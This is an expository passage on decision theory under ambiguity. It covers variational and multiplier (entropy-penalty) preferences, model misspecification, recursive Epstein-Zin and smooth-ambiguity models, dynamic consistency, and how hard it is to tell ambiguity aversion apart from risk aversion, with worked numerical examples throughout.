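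This method recovers c uniquely if utility is unbounded. If utility has a best and a worst level, the difference cannot exceed the gap between them, so the agent's choices cannot reveal whether a cost is very high or infinite. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* shows that there is then a lowest and a highest cost function consistent with her choices. The lowest measures her attitude to uncertainty, and the highest describes the uncertainty she perceives.

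Lowering the penalty c while holding u fixed makes the agent more ambiguity averse without affecting choices among known lotteries. If two agents have the same unbounded u, the one with the lower penalty at every p is more ambiguity averse. Changing u while holding c fixed can also change how the agent treats ambiguous bets, because c is measured in units of utility. For example, doubling u doesn't affect choices among known lotteries, but c must also double to keep choices among ambiguous bets the same. Penalties can therefore be compared across agents only when their utilities are on the same scale.

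### The entropy penalty

The most common penalty is a constant θ times relative entropy, c(p) = θR(p‖p*), where p* is the agent's best guess at the probability law. Hansen and Sargent introduced preferences with this penalty, called *multiplier preferences*, into macroeconomics in 2001 to describe agents who do not fully trust their best guess. A larger θ means the agent trusts p* more.

The minimum has a closed form. Let uₛ be the utility of the payoff in state s, and define a new law p̂ by

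p̂ₛ = p*ₛ exp(−uₛ/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p*ₛ exp(−uₛ/θ).

Taking logarithms and solving for utility gives

uₛ = −θ ln(p̂ₛ/p*ₛ) − θ ln Z.

Averaging this under an arbitrary law p and adding the penalty gives

Σ pₛuₛ + θR(p‖p*) = −θ ln Z + θR(p‖p̂).

The left side is what the agent minimises. On the right, the first term does not depend on p, and the second is never negative and equals zero only when p = p̂. So p̂ is the worst-case law, and the value is

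V(X) = −θ ln E*[exp(−u(X)/θ)],

where E* is the average under p*.

The worst-case law is an *exponential tilt* of the trusted one. The tilt multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−uₛ/θ) and rescales, which moves probability towards states with low utility. If one state has one more unit of utility than another, the tilt divides the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^(1/θ). States with zero probability under the trusted law still have zero probability after the tilt. As θ grows, the tilt fades and V approaches expected utility. As θ shrinks towards zero, V approaches the lowest utility among the states that have positive probability under p*.

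Strzalecki (2007) points out in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that Ellsberg's urns can be used to measure both u and θ. Suppose someone values a bet that pays 100 dollars at 25 dollars if the draw is from Urn II and at 16 dollars if it is from Urn I. If her utility is a power function, the 25-dollar value implies u(x) = √x, since √25 is half of √100. Winning then has utility 10, and the Urn I bet has utility √16 = 4. With equal trusted odds for red and black, the closed form equals 4 when θ is about 12.2. The 9-dollar gap between the two values is her ambiguity premium, and with the same u a larger gap would mean a smaller θ.

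### The penalty applied to two models

In the two-model example with γ = 0.1, the payoff is worth 9.55 if the good model is right and 5.55 if the bad one is. Treat the two models as the states and the reference belief of one half each as the trusted law. It is convenient to measure everything in certainty equivalents, with a penalty weight of 1/η. If w is the weight on the good model, then

V = min over w of { 9.55w + 5.55(1 − w) + (1/η)R(w‖½) }.

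The tilt gives the weight w = 1/(1 + exp(ηΔ)), where Δ = 4 is the model gap. The weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40 at η = 0.1 and to 0.12 at η = 0.5, with values of 7.35 and 6.68. An exponential secondary utility with the same η gave exactly these values.

Only part of the tilt comes from ambiguity aversion. At η = 0.1 the agent is ambiguity neutral, because η = γ, but she still acts as if the good model had a probability of 0.40. Her ordinary risk aversion, applied to the gamble over models, accounts for the fall from 0.50 to 0.40. Ambiguity aversion accounts for the further fall to 0.12.

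The weight of 0.12 also depends on the gamble. If the gap between the models shrank from 4 to 2, the same agent would raise the weight to 0.27. A maxmin agent who allowed any weight from 0.12 to 0.88 would use 0.12 for both gaps. She would also value the original payoff at 6.03 instead of 6.68, because her valuation adds no penalty to offset her pessimism.

### When a penalty is a second utility function

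The two descriptions give the same values in the example because the closed form ranks payoffs the same way as E*[φ(u(X))], where φ(y) = −exp(−y/θ). An entropy penalty is therefore equivalent to an exponential second function for every payoff, provided both apply to the same quantity.

The proviso matters because Maccheroni and colleagues add the penalty to expected utility, whereas the example adds it to certainty equivalents, which are in money. With u(x) = −exp(−0.1x) and θ = 0.124, an agent whose penalty is in utility also values the payoff at 6.68. Adding a sure 10 to the payoff raises its value to 16.68 for the agent whose penalty is in money and to 17.08 for the agent whose penalty is in utility. Extra wealth makes the same gap between models smaller in utility, so the second agent worries about it less. Her secondary utility is v(x) = −exp(−u(x)/θ). Only she satisfies weak certainty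 independence as Maccheroni and colleagues state it, unless η = γ, in which case the first agent maximises expected utility.

The equivalence fails outside the exponential case. Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences are the only variational preferences that also maximise E*[φ(u(X))] for some function φ. The square-root φ that explained Ellsberg's choices in the smooth model therefore has no matching variational penalty. Likewise, a penalty on departures from p* has a matching φ only if it is proportional to relative entropy or is the infinite penalty that gives expected utility.

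One such penalty is the *Gini index*, ½Σ p*ₛ(pₛ/p*ₛ − 1)². Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that with weight θ it leads to a familiar formula,

V(X) = E*[u(X)] − Var*(u(X))/(2θ),

as long as the formula never ranks a better payoff below a worse one. With certainty equivalents and a weight of 1/η, the two-model payoff is worth 7.55 − 2η. This is the small-coefficient approximation to the smooth model, so what was an approximation for one agent is exact for another. The two differ noticeably at η = 0.5, where the value is 6.55 under the Gini penalty and 6.68 under the entropy penalty. The Gini weight on the good model is ½ − η, which reaches zero at that point. Any further improvement in the payoff under the good model would then add nothing to its value. Under the entropy penalty both models always keep some weight, so an improvement under either one always counts.

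### Is relative entropy just convenient?

A common objection is that economists use relative entropy because it makes the algebra easy. Maccheroni and colleagues took a similar view, comparing relative entropy to the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula for consumers' tastes. They doubted that any behaviourally meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy.

Strzalecki found that three of Savage's own axioms do so. A variational preference is a multiplier preference exactly when it also satisfies these conditions:

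- **The sure-thing principle.** If two payoffs agree whenever an event E fails to occur, their ranking does not depend on what they pay in that case.
- **Weak comparative probability.** If the agent would rather bet on one event than another, she would do so whatever the prizes, provided that winning is better than losing.
- **Small-event continuity.** If one payoff is strictly better than another, the states can be divided so finely that changing either payoff on any one piece does not reverse the ranking.

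Savage's axioms lead to a theory of Ellsberg's choices, even though Ellsberg designed his urns to violate them. This is possible because Strzalecki applies the axioms to events with unknown odds, such as draws from Urn I, and treats draws from Urn II as lotteries with known odds. The agent maximises expected utility within each group, but she uses u for the lotteries and the more concave φ(u) for the events, so she is more cautious about the events.

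The same axioms limit what multiplier preferences can explain. With Ellsberg's three-colour urn, people typically prefer a bet on red to one on blue, but prefer "blue or green" to "red or green". The second pair of bets only adds a prize for green to each bet in the first, so the reversal violates the sure-thing principle. If the states are the colours, an agent with multiplier preferences cannot make these choices, whatever her θ. She can make them if the states are the possible contents of the urn, because red then has a known chance of one third in every state while the chance of blue varies. As in the dispute over Epstein's urns, the prediction depends on what the theorist assumes the agent doubts.

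The objection is therefore only partly right. Relative entropy does make calculations easy, but it also has testable consequences that other penalties lack. Many other penalties are easy to work with too. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that for a broad family of them, including the Gini index, computing the value requires only averages under the trusted law and a search over one number. A better reason for choosing relative entropy is its link to statistical evidence, but that argument concerns which doubts are reasonable, and people's actual doubts may follow another pattern.

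### When every model may be wrong

In the two-model example, the penalty applies only to the odds of the models. The agent shifts weight between a normal distribution with mean 10 and one with mean 6, but never considers a third distribution. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, make this point about the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki. If each state stands for a model and the prize in that state is the lottery the model implies, those axioms describe uncertainty about the odds of the models. They do not cover the possibility that the models themselves are wrong, which was the original motivation for multiplier preferences.

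*Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) describes a decision maker with both concerns, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues supply axioms for such a person in the version of their paper published in 2025. They call the models on the agent's list *structured*, because each has some scientific or practical rationale, and all other laws *unstructured*. Their main rule is

V(X) = min over p of { Eₚ[u(X)] + min over listed models m of c(p, m) }.

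The penalty on an unstructured law depends on its distance from the nearest listed model. With an entropy penalty of weight λ, the rule reduces to two steps. The agent first values the payoff under each listed model, using the closed form for multiplier preferences with that model as the trusted law, and then takes the lowest of these values. If λ is infinite, she trusts the listed models fully and the rule becomes maxmin over the list.

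Suppose the agent in the example is risk neutral, with u(x) = x, but fears misspecification with λ = 10. For a normal law, the exponential tilt lowers the mean by the variance divided by λ, here 0.9, and leaves the variance unchanged. Adding the penalty offsets half of that reduction. The payoff is therefore worth 9.55 under the good model and 5.55 under the bad one, and its value under the rule is 5.55. This value comes from a normal law with mean 5.1, which is not on her list. Risk aversion of γ = 0.1 gave the same two values without any fear of misspecification, so one cannot tell from these values alone which attitude she has.

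The axioms describe two rankings. The first contains only comparisons the agent can defend under every listed model, after allowing for that model's possible errors, so it may leave some pairs of payoffs unranked. The second describes her choices and must rank every pair. An axiom called *caution* connects them by requiring her to choose a sure prize over an uncertain payoff unless the first ranking favours the payoff, which is why the rule takes the lowest value across models.

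Weak certainty independence is again essential. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that if either ranking satisfied the stronger certainty independence, the agent would apply maxmin to the listed models, as if she did not fear that they were all wrong. In their theory, someone who fears misspecification must therefore respond to the size of the stakes.

Caution also fixes the attitude to ambiguity at its extreme, so only the fear of misspecification can vary. Without caution, the agent can combine the values under the models less pessimistically. One version uses an exponential second function with a parameter ξ, where a smaller ξ means more aversion to ambiguity. This is equivalent to a separate entropy penalty, with weight ξ, on departures from the reference belief. For the risk-neutral agent, the two parameters give the following values.

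| | No ambiguity penalty (ξ → ∞) | ξ = 2 | Worst model only (ξ → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts each model (λ → ∞) | 8.00 | 7.13 | 6.00 |
| Fears misspecification (λ = 10) | 7.55 | 6.68 | 5.55 |

Moving down a column lowers the value by 0.45 and reflects only the fear that each model is wrong, while moving along a row reflects only doubt about which model to use. The two effects add up exactly here because both models have the same variance, so the fear that each is wrong lowers both values equally and the gap between them stays at 4.

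If every listed model may be wrong, it no longer makes sense to read a reference belief of one half as the probability that the good model is right. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading it instead as the probability that the good model is the one on the list that best approximates the true law. The agent can hold such a belief even if she is sure that neither model is exactly right.

The two fears are distinct only if λ and ξ differ. If both equal 10, the payoff is worth 7.35, the same as if the agent averaged the two models into one probability distribution and applied a single penalty of weight 10 to departures from it. Any other set of models with the same average distribution would give the same value.

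## Carrying both attitudes through time

The agent in the two-model example values a single payment one period away. When income arrives over many periods, she must also weigh consumption today against an uncertain future. Because she learns about the models as payments come in, the plan that looks best today may no longer look best next year.

### Epstein–Zin utility

Recursive valuation, as already noted, separates aversion to gambles from aversion to uneven consumption over time. Epstein–Zin preferences give each of these attitudes its own number. Let Cₜ be consumption at date t and Uₜ the value of everything from date t onwards. Then

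Uₜ = [(1 − β)Cₜ^(1−ρ) + βRₜ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), where Rₜ = (Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

Rₜ is the certainty equivalent of next period's value under a power utility function. Here γ measures *relative* risk aversion, which concerns gambles over a given share of consumption, whereas γ in the exponential examples concerned gambles over a given amount. The discount factor β sets the weight on the future, and ρ measures dislike of uneven consumption over time. Its inverse, 1/ρ, is the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which measures how strongly the agent shifts consumption toward a date when consumption at that date becomes cheaper. If ρ = γ, the agent ranks plans by discounted expected utility. Value is measured in units of consumption, and consuming c at every date forever has a value of exactly c.

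### A third parameter

Epstein–Zin utility needs one probability law for the expectation in Rₜ. The recursion of Hayashi and Miao replaces that expectation with the two steps of the smooth model, applied to next period's value:

Vₜ = W(Cₜ, v⁻¹(Σ πₘ v(u⁻¹(Eₘ[u(Vₜ₊₁)])))).

The agent then uses the time aggregator W to combine the result with consumption today. Her beliefs πₘ change over time according to Bayes' rule. Ju and Miao (2009), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, use this structure to separate aversion to risk, aversion to ambiguity and willingness to substitute over time. Their version keeps the Epstein–Zin aggregator and makes u and v power functions, so that

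Rₜ = {Σ πₘ (Eₘ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^((1−η)/(1−γ))}^(1/(1−η)).

The coefficient γ applies within each model, η applies across models, and ρ applies across dates. As before, the agent is ambiguity averse when η > γ. When η = γ, she has Epstein–Zin utility.

Power functions require positive payoffs, and a normally distributed payoff can be negative. Suppose instead that the agent consumes 9 today and then, starting tomorrow, either 12 forever or 4 forever. The probability of 12 is 3/4 under the good model and 1/4 under the bad one, so the means are still 10 and 6. She still gives each model a probability of one half. Let β = 0.9, ρ = 0.5, γ = 2 and η = 8.

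1. With γ = 2, the certainty equivalent is the inverse of the average of 1/x. Under the good model it is 1/(0.75/12 + 0.25/4) = 8, and under the bad one it is 1/(0.25/12 + 0.75/4) = 4.8.
2. With η = 8, she combines them into (½ × 8⁻⁷ + ½ × 4.8⁻⁷)^(−1/7) = 5.28.
3. With ρ = 0.5, the value today is (0.1 × √9 + 0.9 × √5.28)² = 5.61.

Changing one coefficient at a time gives the following figures.

| ρ | γ | η | Good model | Bad model | Certainty equivalent of tomorrow | Value today |
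|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8.00 | 4.80 | 5.28 | 5.61 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 (neutral) | 8.00 | 4.80 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8.00 | 4.80 | 5.28 | 5.51 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 6.13 | 4.38 | 4.78 | 5.14 |

Raising ρ affects only the last step, and η has no effect on the first, but γ affects every step after its own. Raising γ from 2 to 4 lowers the value under both models and brings the two values closer together, so the agent has less model uncertainty to dislike. The ambiguity premium, measured against an agent with η = γ, falls from 0.72 to 0.20. With exponential utility and equal variances, the gap between the models did not depend on γ, so raising γ did not narrow it.

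An earlier dynamic version of the smooth model (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2009) adds up discounted utilities, so u controls attitudes to both risk and time. Hayashi and Miao object that this makes a change in risk aversion hard to interpret. Separating these attitudes makes the mathematics harder, because the usual methods for finding optimal plans rely on expectations that enter linearly. Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, prove that for 0 < ρ ≤ 1 < γ < η an optimal plan exists in a broad class of problems, and that repeatedly applying the recursion converges to its value.

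### Two penalties at every date

Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, reach a similar structure from the side of penalties. Their agent observes signals but not a hidden state, which may simply be the identity of the right model. She applies two entropy penalties in turn:

- within each model, V(m) = −θ₁ ln Eₘ[exp(−Vₜ₊₁/θ₁)];
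- across models, V = −θ₂ ln Σ πₘ exp(−V(m)/θ₂).

θ₁, like λ earlier, measures trust in each model, and θ₂, like ξ, measures trust in the probabilities πₘ. Hayashi and Miao obtain the same formulas from their own recursion when u and v are exponential, with coefficients 1/θ₁ and 1/θ₂, and W is a discounted sum.

One can read each minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent who picks the law that hurts the agent most, after allowing for the penalty. With many dates, it matters whether that opponent chooses once or again in every period.

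In the version with commitment, an opponent picks one probability law for the entire future at date 0. The agent discounts later utility, but the entropy penalty on the opponent is not discounted. With β = 0.9, a loss 20 periods ahead counts for 12% of its size, while the penalty for making it more likely stays the same. The opponent therefore gains little by distorting the probabilities of distant events, and the agent's doubts about her model fade over time. Her effective penalty weight at date t is θ/βᵗ, which grows without limit.

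Without commitment, a new opponent chooses at each date, and the agent discounts the penalties along with the utilities. Her doubts then persist, and she can follow the same decision rule in every period, but her worst-case beliefs about the models are no longer consistent over time. Suppose the payoff of the original two-model example arrives at date 2, she learns nothing before then, β = 0.9 and both penalty weights equal 2. At date 1, the discounted gap between the models is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the opponent's weight on the good model is 1/(1 + e^(3.6/2)) = 0.14. At date 0, the gap is 3.24 and the weight is 0.17. Since no news arrives between the two dates, the date-0 opponent would keep the weight at 0.17, but the date-1 opponent picks 0.14.

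The two weights would agree if β were 1. Hansen and Sargent show that in general the conflict disappears if there is no discounting and current utility does not depend directly on the hidden state. They attribute the conflict to the difference between choosing an action, which concerns the future, and estimating the hidden state, which relies on the past. The conflict affects only beliefs about the hidden state, which nobody observes. The period-by-period distortions of the signals still combine into one coherent probability law. When utility does not depend directly on the hidden state, the agent needs only that law to make her decisions, and it is also the law that matters for asset prices.

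### Keeping to a plan

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if she later wants to carry out the plan she chose at the start. She satisfies *consequentialism* if her choices don't depend on what she would have received in events that she knows have not happened. Together, these properties let her solve a problem backwards from the last date. Expected utility has both properties whatever information arrives.

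Ambiguity aversion can make an agent's choices dynamically inconsistent. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, use Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with yellow balls in place of green. The agent has linear u and φ(y) = ln(1 + y), and considers every mix equally likely. She prefers 100 dollars on "blue or yellow", which wins with a known chance of 2/3, to 100 dollars on "red or yellow".

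Now suppose someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow before she has to choose. If it is yellow, both bets win; otherwise, she is choosing between blue and red. If she learns that it is not yellow and updates the probabilities within each possible mix, but keeps the mixes equally likely, she prefers red. Before the news, the first bet scored 4.21 and the second 4.17; afterwards, they score 3.69 and 3.98. Since she can foresee the switch, she would pay a small sum not to be told.

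Hanany and Klibanoff avoid such reversals with a weaker requirement. After the news, the agent must still prefer the option she planned to take, but she may reorder the others. Her updated beliefs then depend on her plan and on the options she had, so consequentialism does not fully hold.

The more common remedy is to fix in advance the order in which information arrives and require consistency only along that sequence. Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that, in the maxmin model, the set of probability laws must then be *rectangular*, meaning that the agent can combine any admissible probabilities for the next step with any admissible law for what follows each outcome. If an asset makes repeated payments, a set containing only "always the good model" and "always the bad model" is not rectangular. A rectangular set would also have to include a first payment from the good model followed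 by later payments from the bad one, even if the agent thinks that the model never changes.

Penalties face a similar restriction. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, give a condition under which variational preferences are time consistent and have a recursive form. One can see what is at stake by writing the recursion with the same one-step penalty c₊ at every date,

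Vₜ = u(Cₜ) + β min over p of {Eₚ[Vₜ₊₁] + c₊(p)},

and substituting it into itself. If P is a law for the whole future, P₁ is what it implies about the next shock and P|s is what it implies after shock s, then the total penalty is

c(P) = β{c₊(P₁) + E_P[c(P|s)]}.

The penalty on P is therefore the discounted expected sum of the penalties on its separate steps. A law that is too pessimistic at every date incurs a penalty at every date, so the agent cannot treat a persistent error as a single mistake. Undiscounted entropy, the penalty in the commitment problem, is also an expected sum over steps, but without the factor of β for each step. An agent who uses it is consistent over time only if her trust in the model grows as θ/βᵗ. If she starts again at date 1 with the original θ, she may abandon her plan.

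### The smooth model over several dates

There are two ways to apply the smooth model to a long horizon. The agent can apply u and v once to complete plans, with each model describing the entire future, or she can apply them step by step as Hayashi and Miao do. With expected utility the answers agree. Savochkin and colleagues ask when the smooth model can be applied to complete plans while satisfying both consistency properties, if the agent first learns which of two events has occurred. Under mild technical conditions they find three cases:

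- the agent has no ambiguity about the probabilities of the two events;
- she has no ambiguity left once she knows which event has occurred;
- φ is exponential, and her beliefs satisfy a further restriction.

The third case is the only one with ambiguity at both stages. Its restriction on beliefs requires that her ranking of payoffs within an event not depend on the event's probability. This is demanding because a likelier event carries higher stakes, and an agent with exponential φ is more cautious when stakes are higher. Her doubts within the event must therefore shrink by just enough to compensate. In one of their examples, an event with two states has a probability of 1/3 or 2/3. If it is 1/3, the chance of the first state within the event is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. If it is 2/3, that chance is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so her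 beliefs are more concentrated around the middle.

Ordinary learning about two models fails this test. Suppose the asset makes two payments, each either 12 or 4, and the same model governs both. Each payment is more likely to be high under the good model. If an agent applies the smooth formula to the complete plan, her choices after a high first payment depend on what she would have received had it been low, even if φ is exponential.

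The step-by-step recursion is consistent by construction. But if an agent faces ambiguity at both stages and has a φ that is not exponential, the theorem implies that the recursion differs from the smooth model applied to complete plans. This affects the meaning of η, which can be inferred directly from the value of a bet that pays off in one step. The value of a long-lived asset instead reflects repeated use of v on values that already contain an ambiguity discount.

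### The price of monotonicity

The exponential case appears again in a more general theorem. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) does not assume the smooth model, maxmin or any particular penalty. In its basic setting, a shock occurs every period, as if the agent drew one ball from a new Ellsberg urn each time. The paper assumes the following about her preferences over consumption plans.

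1. She can rank all plans, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and she is not indifferent between all of them.
2. She ranks plans that do not depend on the shocks by discounted expected utility. This follows from axioms on time separability, stationarity and independence.
3. Her preferences are *stationary*. If she prefers one plan to another, she still does when both are delayed by a period, along with all news about them, and the same consumption comes first.
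4. She is dynamically consistent. If two plans offer the same consumption today and one is at least as good as the other after every possible shock, it is at least as good today.
5. Her preferences are *monotone*. If one plan leads to a stream of consumption at least as good as another's along every sequence of shocks, she finds it at least as good overall.

These premises imply *constant absolute ambiguity aversion*, meaning that her discount for ambiguity does not depend on how well off she is. By monotonicity, only the discounted utility along each sequence of shocks matters. Suppose she finds an uncertain plan as good as a sure stream worth 5 units of utility. If both start one period later, after the same consumption worth k units, stationarity keeps them equally good, so the delayed plan, including that consumption, is worth k + 5β. This holds for every k, so an extra unit of sure utility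 always adds one unit of value. Marinacci and colleagues use this to show that her valuation of complete plans and her one-step certainty equivalent both have this property.

If the agent is also uncertainty averse, in the sense that she likes mixing equally good plans, her preferences must be variational. An economist who accepts all the premises can then use maxmin, multiplier preferences or another penalty that fits the recursion, but can use the smooth model only in special cases such as an exponential φ. If the agent learns from earlier shocks, her attitude must still be constant after every history, but the equation that connects one-step values to the values of complete plans becomes a separate condition for each history. In the basic setting there is only one such equation, and an experimenter could test it in the laboratory by measuring how a subject values complete plans and then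 checking whether any one-step certainty equivalent could produce those values.

The three-parameter model violates monotonicity. Suppose ρ = γ = 0, so that the agent minds neither risk nor uneven consumption, and η = ½, so that she is ambiguity averse. The earlier bet on red, from an urn with either 25 or 75 red balls out of 100, now has a prize of 100, and she values it at 46.7. The violation appears in how she ranks two plans when β = 0.9.

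- Plan A gives her 90 at date 1 and the result of the bet at date 2.
- Plan B gives her nothing at date 1, and at date 2 it gives her 100 plus the result of the bet.

The two plans have the same discounted value whichever ball she draws, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. But at date 1 she values plan A at 90 + 0.9 × 46.7 = 132.0 and plan B at 134.1, because the bet troubles her less when she already has 100 at the date of the draw. If plan B's sure payment falls from 100 to 99, she values it at 133.1 and still prefers it, even though it now leaves her worse off than plan A whichever ball she draws.

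The violation disappears when ρ = 1, the case of logarithmic utility over time. Ren and Stachurski point out that the recursion then contains two exponential adjustments, as in robust control. In terms of log value, these are Hansen and Sargent's two penalties, with θ₁ = 1/(γ − 1) and θ₂ = 1/(η − 1) when both coefficients exceed 1. Preferences with ρ = 1 are therefore monotone for any choice of γ and η. For any other ρ, the three-parameter model is monotone only if ρ = γ = η, which reduces it to discounted expected utility.

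Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand had found the central restriction in 2017. According to Marinacci and colleagues, the 2017 paper showed that monotonicity is equivalent to a one-step certainty equivalent that rises one for one with sure gains. That result holds for a broader class of recursive preferences, including ones that are not separable over time. The newer theorem also covers how an agent values complete plans, which reflects her attitudes to ambiguity about the whole future. Her one-step certainty equivalent shows only how she treats plans whose uncertainty ends after one period.

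Marinacci and colleagues call monotonicity a basic tenet of rationality, and plan B shows why. But constant ambiguity aversion conflicts with Baillon and Placido's experiments, in which many subjects became less ambiguity averse as they became better off. The restriction is milder than it sounds in one respect, because it applies to utility, not money. With logarithmic utility, adding the same utility at every date means multiplying consumption by a constant, so the ambiguity premium can grow in proportion to wealth. A recursive model in which ambiguity aversion falls as utility rises must allow choices like plan B.

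### When the agent learns the outcome

Even if an agent satisfies all these premises, a change in her ambiguity aversion can also change her preference about when to learn the outcome of a bet. People may have such a preference even if they cannot act on the news. In the Epstein–Zin model, an agent with γ > ρ prefers to learn early, and one with γ = ρ is indifferent. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, shows that ambiguity aversion can rarely be added to the second agent's preferences without removing her indifference.

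He studies agents who value consumption recursively, with ordinary discounting and an ambiguity-averse certainty equivalent in each period. Only maxmin agents, who include expected-utility maximisers as a special case, are always indifferent to when they learn about uncertain outcomes. All agents with variational preferences weakly prefer to learn early, and those who are not maxmin agents strictly prefer it in some cases.

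Suppose an agent with an entropy penalty and θ = 1 bets on a colour from Ellsberg's Urn I, where winning is worth 1 unit of utility and losing is worth 0. The agent values the bet at 0.38 if it pays immediately. Now suppose it pays at date 2 and β = 0.9.

- If the draw takes place at date 2, she applies her caution to the full stake of 1 and then discounts twice, which gives 0.81 × 0.380 = 0.308.
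- If the draw takes place at date 1, a win at that point is worth only 0.9. She values a bet with this smaller stake at 0.352, and discounting once gives 0.317.

A variational agent is less cautious about small stakes, so she benefits when discounting shrinks the stake before she faces the uncertainty. A maxmin agent who allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally cautious at every stake, so she values the bet at 0.324 in both cases.

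Similar reasoning applies to uncertainty that persists. Suppose the agent receives 0 or 1 unit of utility at each of two dates. If the utility at each date depends on a draw from a new urn, the agent with the entropy penalty values the plan at 0.65. If one draw determines the utility at both dates, she values it at 0.50, because the stake on that draw is nearly twice as large. The maxmin agent values both plans at 0.68. Strzalecki calls the preference for separate draws aversion to *long-run risk* and shows that it arises in all the ambiguity models economists commonly use except maxmin.

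In the smooth model, the preference about timing depends on φ. If utility can take any value, positive or negative, early resolution is always at least as good as late resolution when the measure of ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, stays between βA and A for some constant A. With β = 0.9, this measure can vary by only about 10%. If utility is never negative, a weaker condition is enough, and it allows power functions. Ambiguity aversion can therefore create a preference about timing in the three-parameter model even when ρ = γ. For example, if the agent with ρ = γ = 0 and η = ½ consumes 100 at date 1 and the bet on red pays at date 2, she values the plan at 142.0 when the draw is at date 2 and at 144.1 when it is at date 1.

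Attitudes to when uncertainty is resolved are still easier to separate from ambiguity aversion than from unusual attitudes to known odds. Chew and Epstein found in 1989 that when the probabilities are known, expected utility is the only theory in its class that guarantees indifference to timing. When the probabilities are unknown, the maxmin model also allows this indifference. An economist can use it to study ambiguity aversion without any preference about timing, but must accept that ambiguity aversion in the model does not vary with the size of the stakes.

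With multiplier preferences, the degree of ambiguity aversion and the strength of the timing preference correspond one-to-one. Strzalecki shows that the same choices also fit an agent who takes ordinary expectations under the trusted probability law but combines present and future nonlinearly. He therefore warns against attributing all of these models' success in explaining asset prices to ambiguity aversion, because much recent work explains the same facts by a preference for early resolution of uncertainty and an aversion to long-run risk.

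## When risk aversion and distrust of the model cannot be told apart

An entropy penalty makes ambiguity aversion hard to distinguish from a preference for early news, and also from risk aversion. Under each model in the two-model example, a risk-neutral agent who feared misspecification and an agent with γ = 0.1 who trusted the models gave the payoff the same value. When there is one source of uncertainty and one reference probability law, every agent with an entropy penalty makes the same choices as some more risk-averse agent who trusts that law.

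In closed form, multiplier preferences rank payoffs by expected utility under the trusted probability law, with −exp(−u/θ) in place of the utility function u. Strzalecki therefore concludes that a decision maker's choices reveal this combined function, but not u and θ separately.

Suppose everyone knows that the good model is right, so the payoff is normal with mean 10 and variance 9. Consider three agents:

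- one with u(x) = −exp(−0.2x) and no doubts about the model;
- one who is risk neutral, with u(x) = x, and has a penalty weight of θ = 5;
- one who is both risk averse and doubtful, with u(x) = −ln(1 + exp(−0.2x)) and θ = 1.

All three value the payoff at 9.1 and agree on every other payoff. Strzalecki shows that if the combined function has an upper limit, as it does here, an observer can pick any θ and find a u that fits the choices.

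### Logarithmic utility over many periods

The same thing happens in recursive valuation. When ρ = 1, so that the agent has logarithmic utility over time, the Epstein–Zin formula becomes

ln Uₜ = (1 − β) ln Cₜ + β ln Rₜ.

Let cₜ = ln Cₜ and measure value by Lₜ = ln Uₜ/(1 − β). Substituting the definition of Rₜ and dividing by 1 − β gives

Lₜ = cₜ − βθ ln Eₜ[exp(−Lₜ₊₁/θ)], where θ = 1/((1 − β)(γ − 1)).

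The last term is the closed form for an entropy penalty, so the same equation is

Lₜ = cₜ + β min over p of {Eₚ[Lₜ₊₁] + θR(p‖p*)}.

In the first version, the agent has risk aversion γ and trusts p*. In the second, she has ordinary logarithmic utility, with risk aversion of 1, and doubts p*. To get from one to the other, use γ = 1 + 1/((1 − β)θ). With a quarterly β of 0.995, for instance, an agent with γ = 50 and no doubts ranks all consumption plans exactly as an agent with γ = 1 and θ = 4.08 does. (The factor 1 − β comes from the units of L. For ln U itself, the penalty weight is 1/(γ − 1), as in the three-parameter model.)

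Skiadas (2003), in *Robust control and recursive utility*, proves the result in continuous time, where news arrives as a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Suppose the agent considers only laws that agree with the trusted one about which events are impossible. Such a law can differ from the trusted one only by adding a drift x to the news. If s measures how strongly her future value responds to news, the drift changes her value by sx per unit of time and incurs a penalty of θx²/2. The sum is lowest at x = −s/θ, where it equals −s²/(2θ). She therefore acts like someone with a standard form of recursive utility who trusts the model but dislikes variance in her future value. Other economists had noticed the match by comparing the equations for optimal plans in particular models, but Skiadas's proof needs no assumption about how consumption or prices evolve.

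One of his illustrations is an investor with logarithmic utility and a finite life, who faces returns with a constant mean and variance. Doubt scales down the share of wealth she would otherwise hold in risky assets by the factor

δθ/(1 + δθ − e^(−δ(T−t))),

where δ is her discount rate and T − t is the time she has left. With δ = 0.02 and θ = 25, the factor is 0.48 when she has 40 years left and 0.84 when she has five, so she buys more risky assets as she ages. An observer could put this down to doubts that matter less as her horizon shortens, or to recursive risk aversion with the same effect.

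### Why 2 plus 5 behaves like 7

The problem is easiest to see in a portfolio. An investor with power utility and risk aversion γ divides her wealth between a safe asset that returns r and a risky one with mean return μ and standard deviation σ. Robert Merton showed in 1969 that she should put a share (μ − r)/(γσ²) in the risky asset. Maenhout (2004), in *Robust portfolio rules and asset pricing*, adds an entropy penalty, because the investor isn't sure of μ. Her distrust has its own parameter, here called ν, and the share becomes

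(μ − r)/((γ + ν)σ²).

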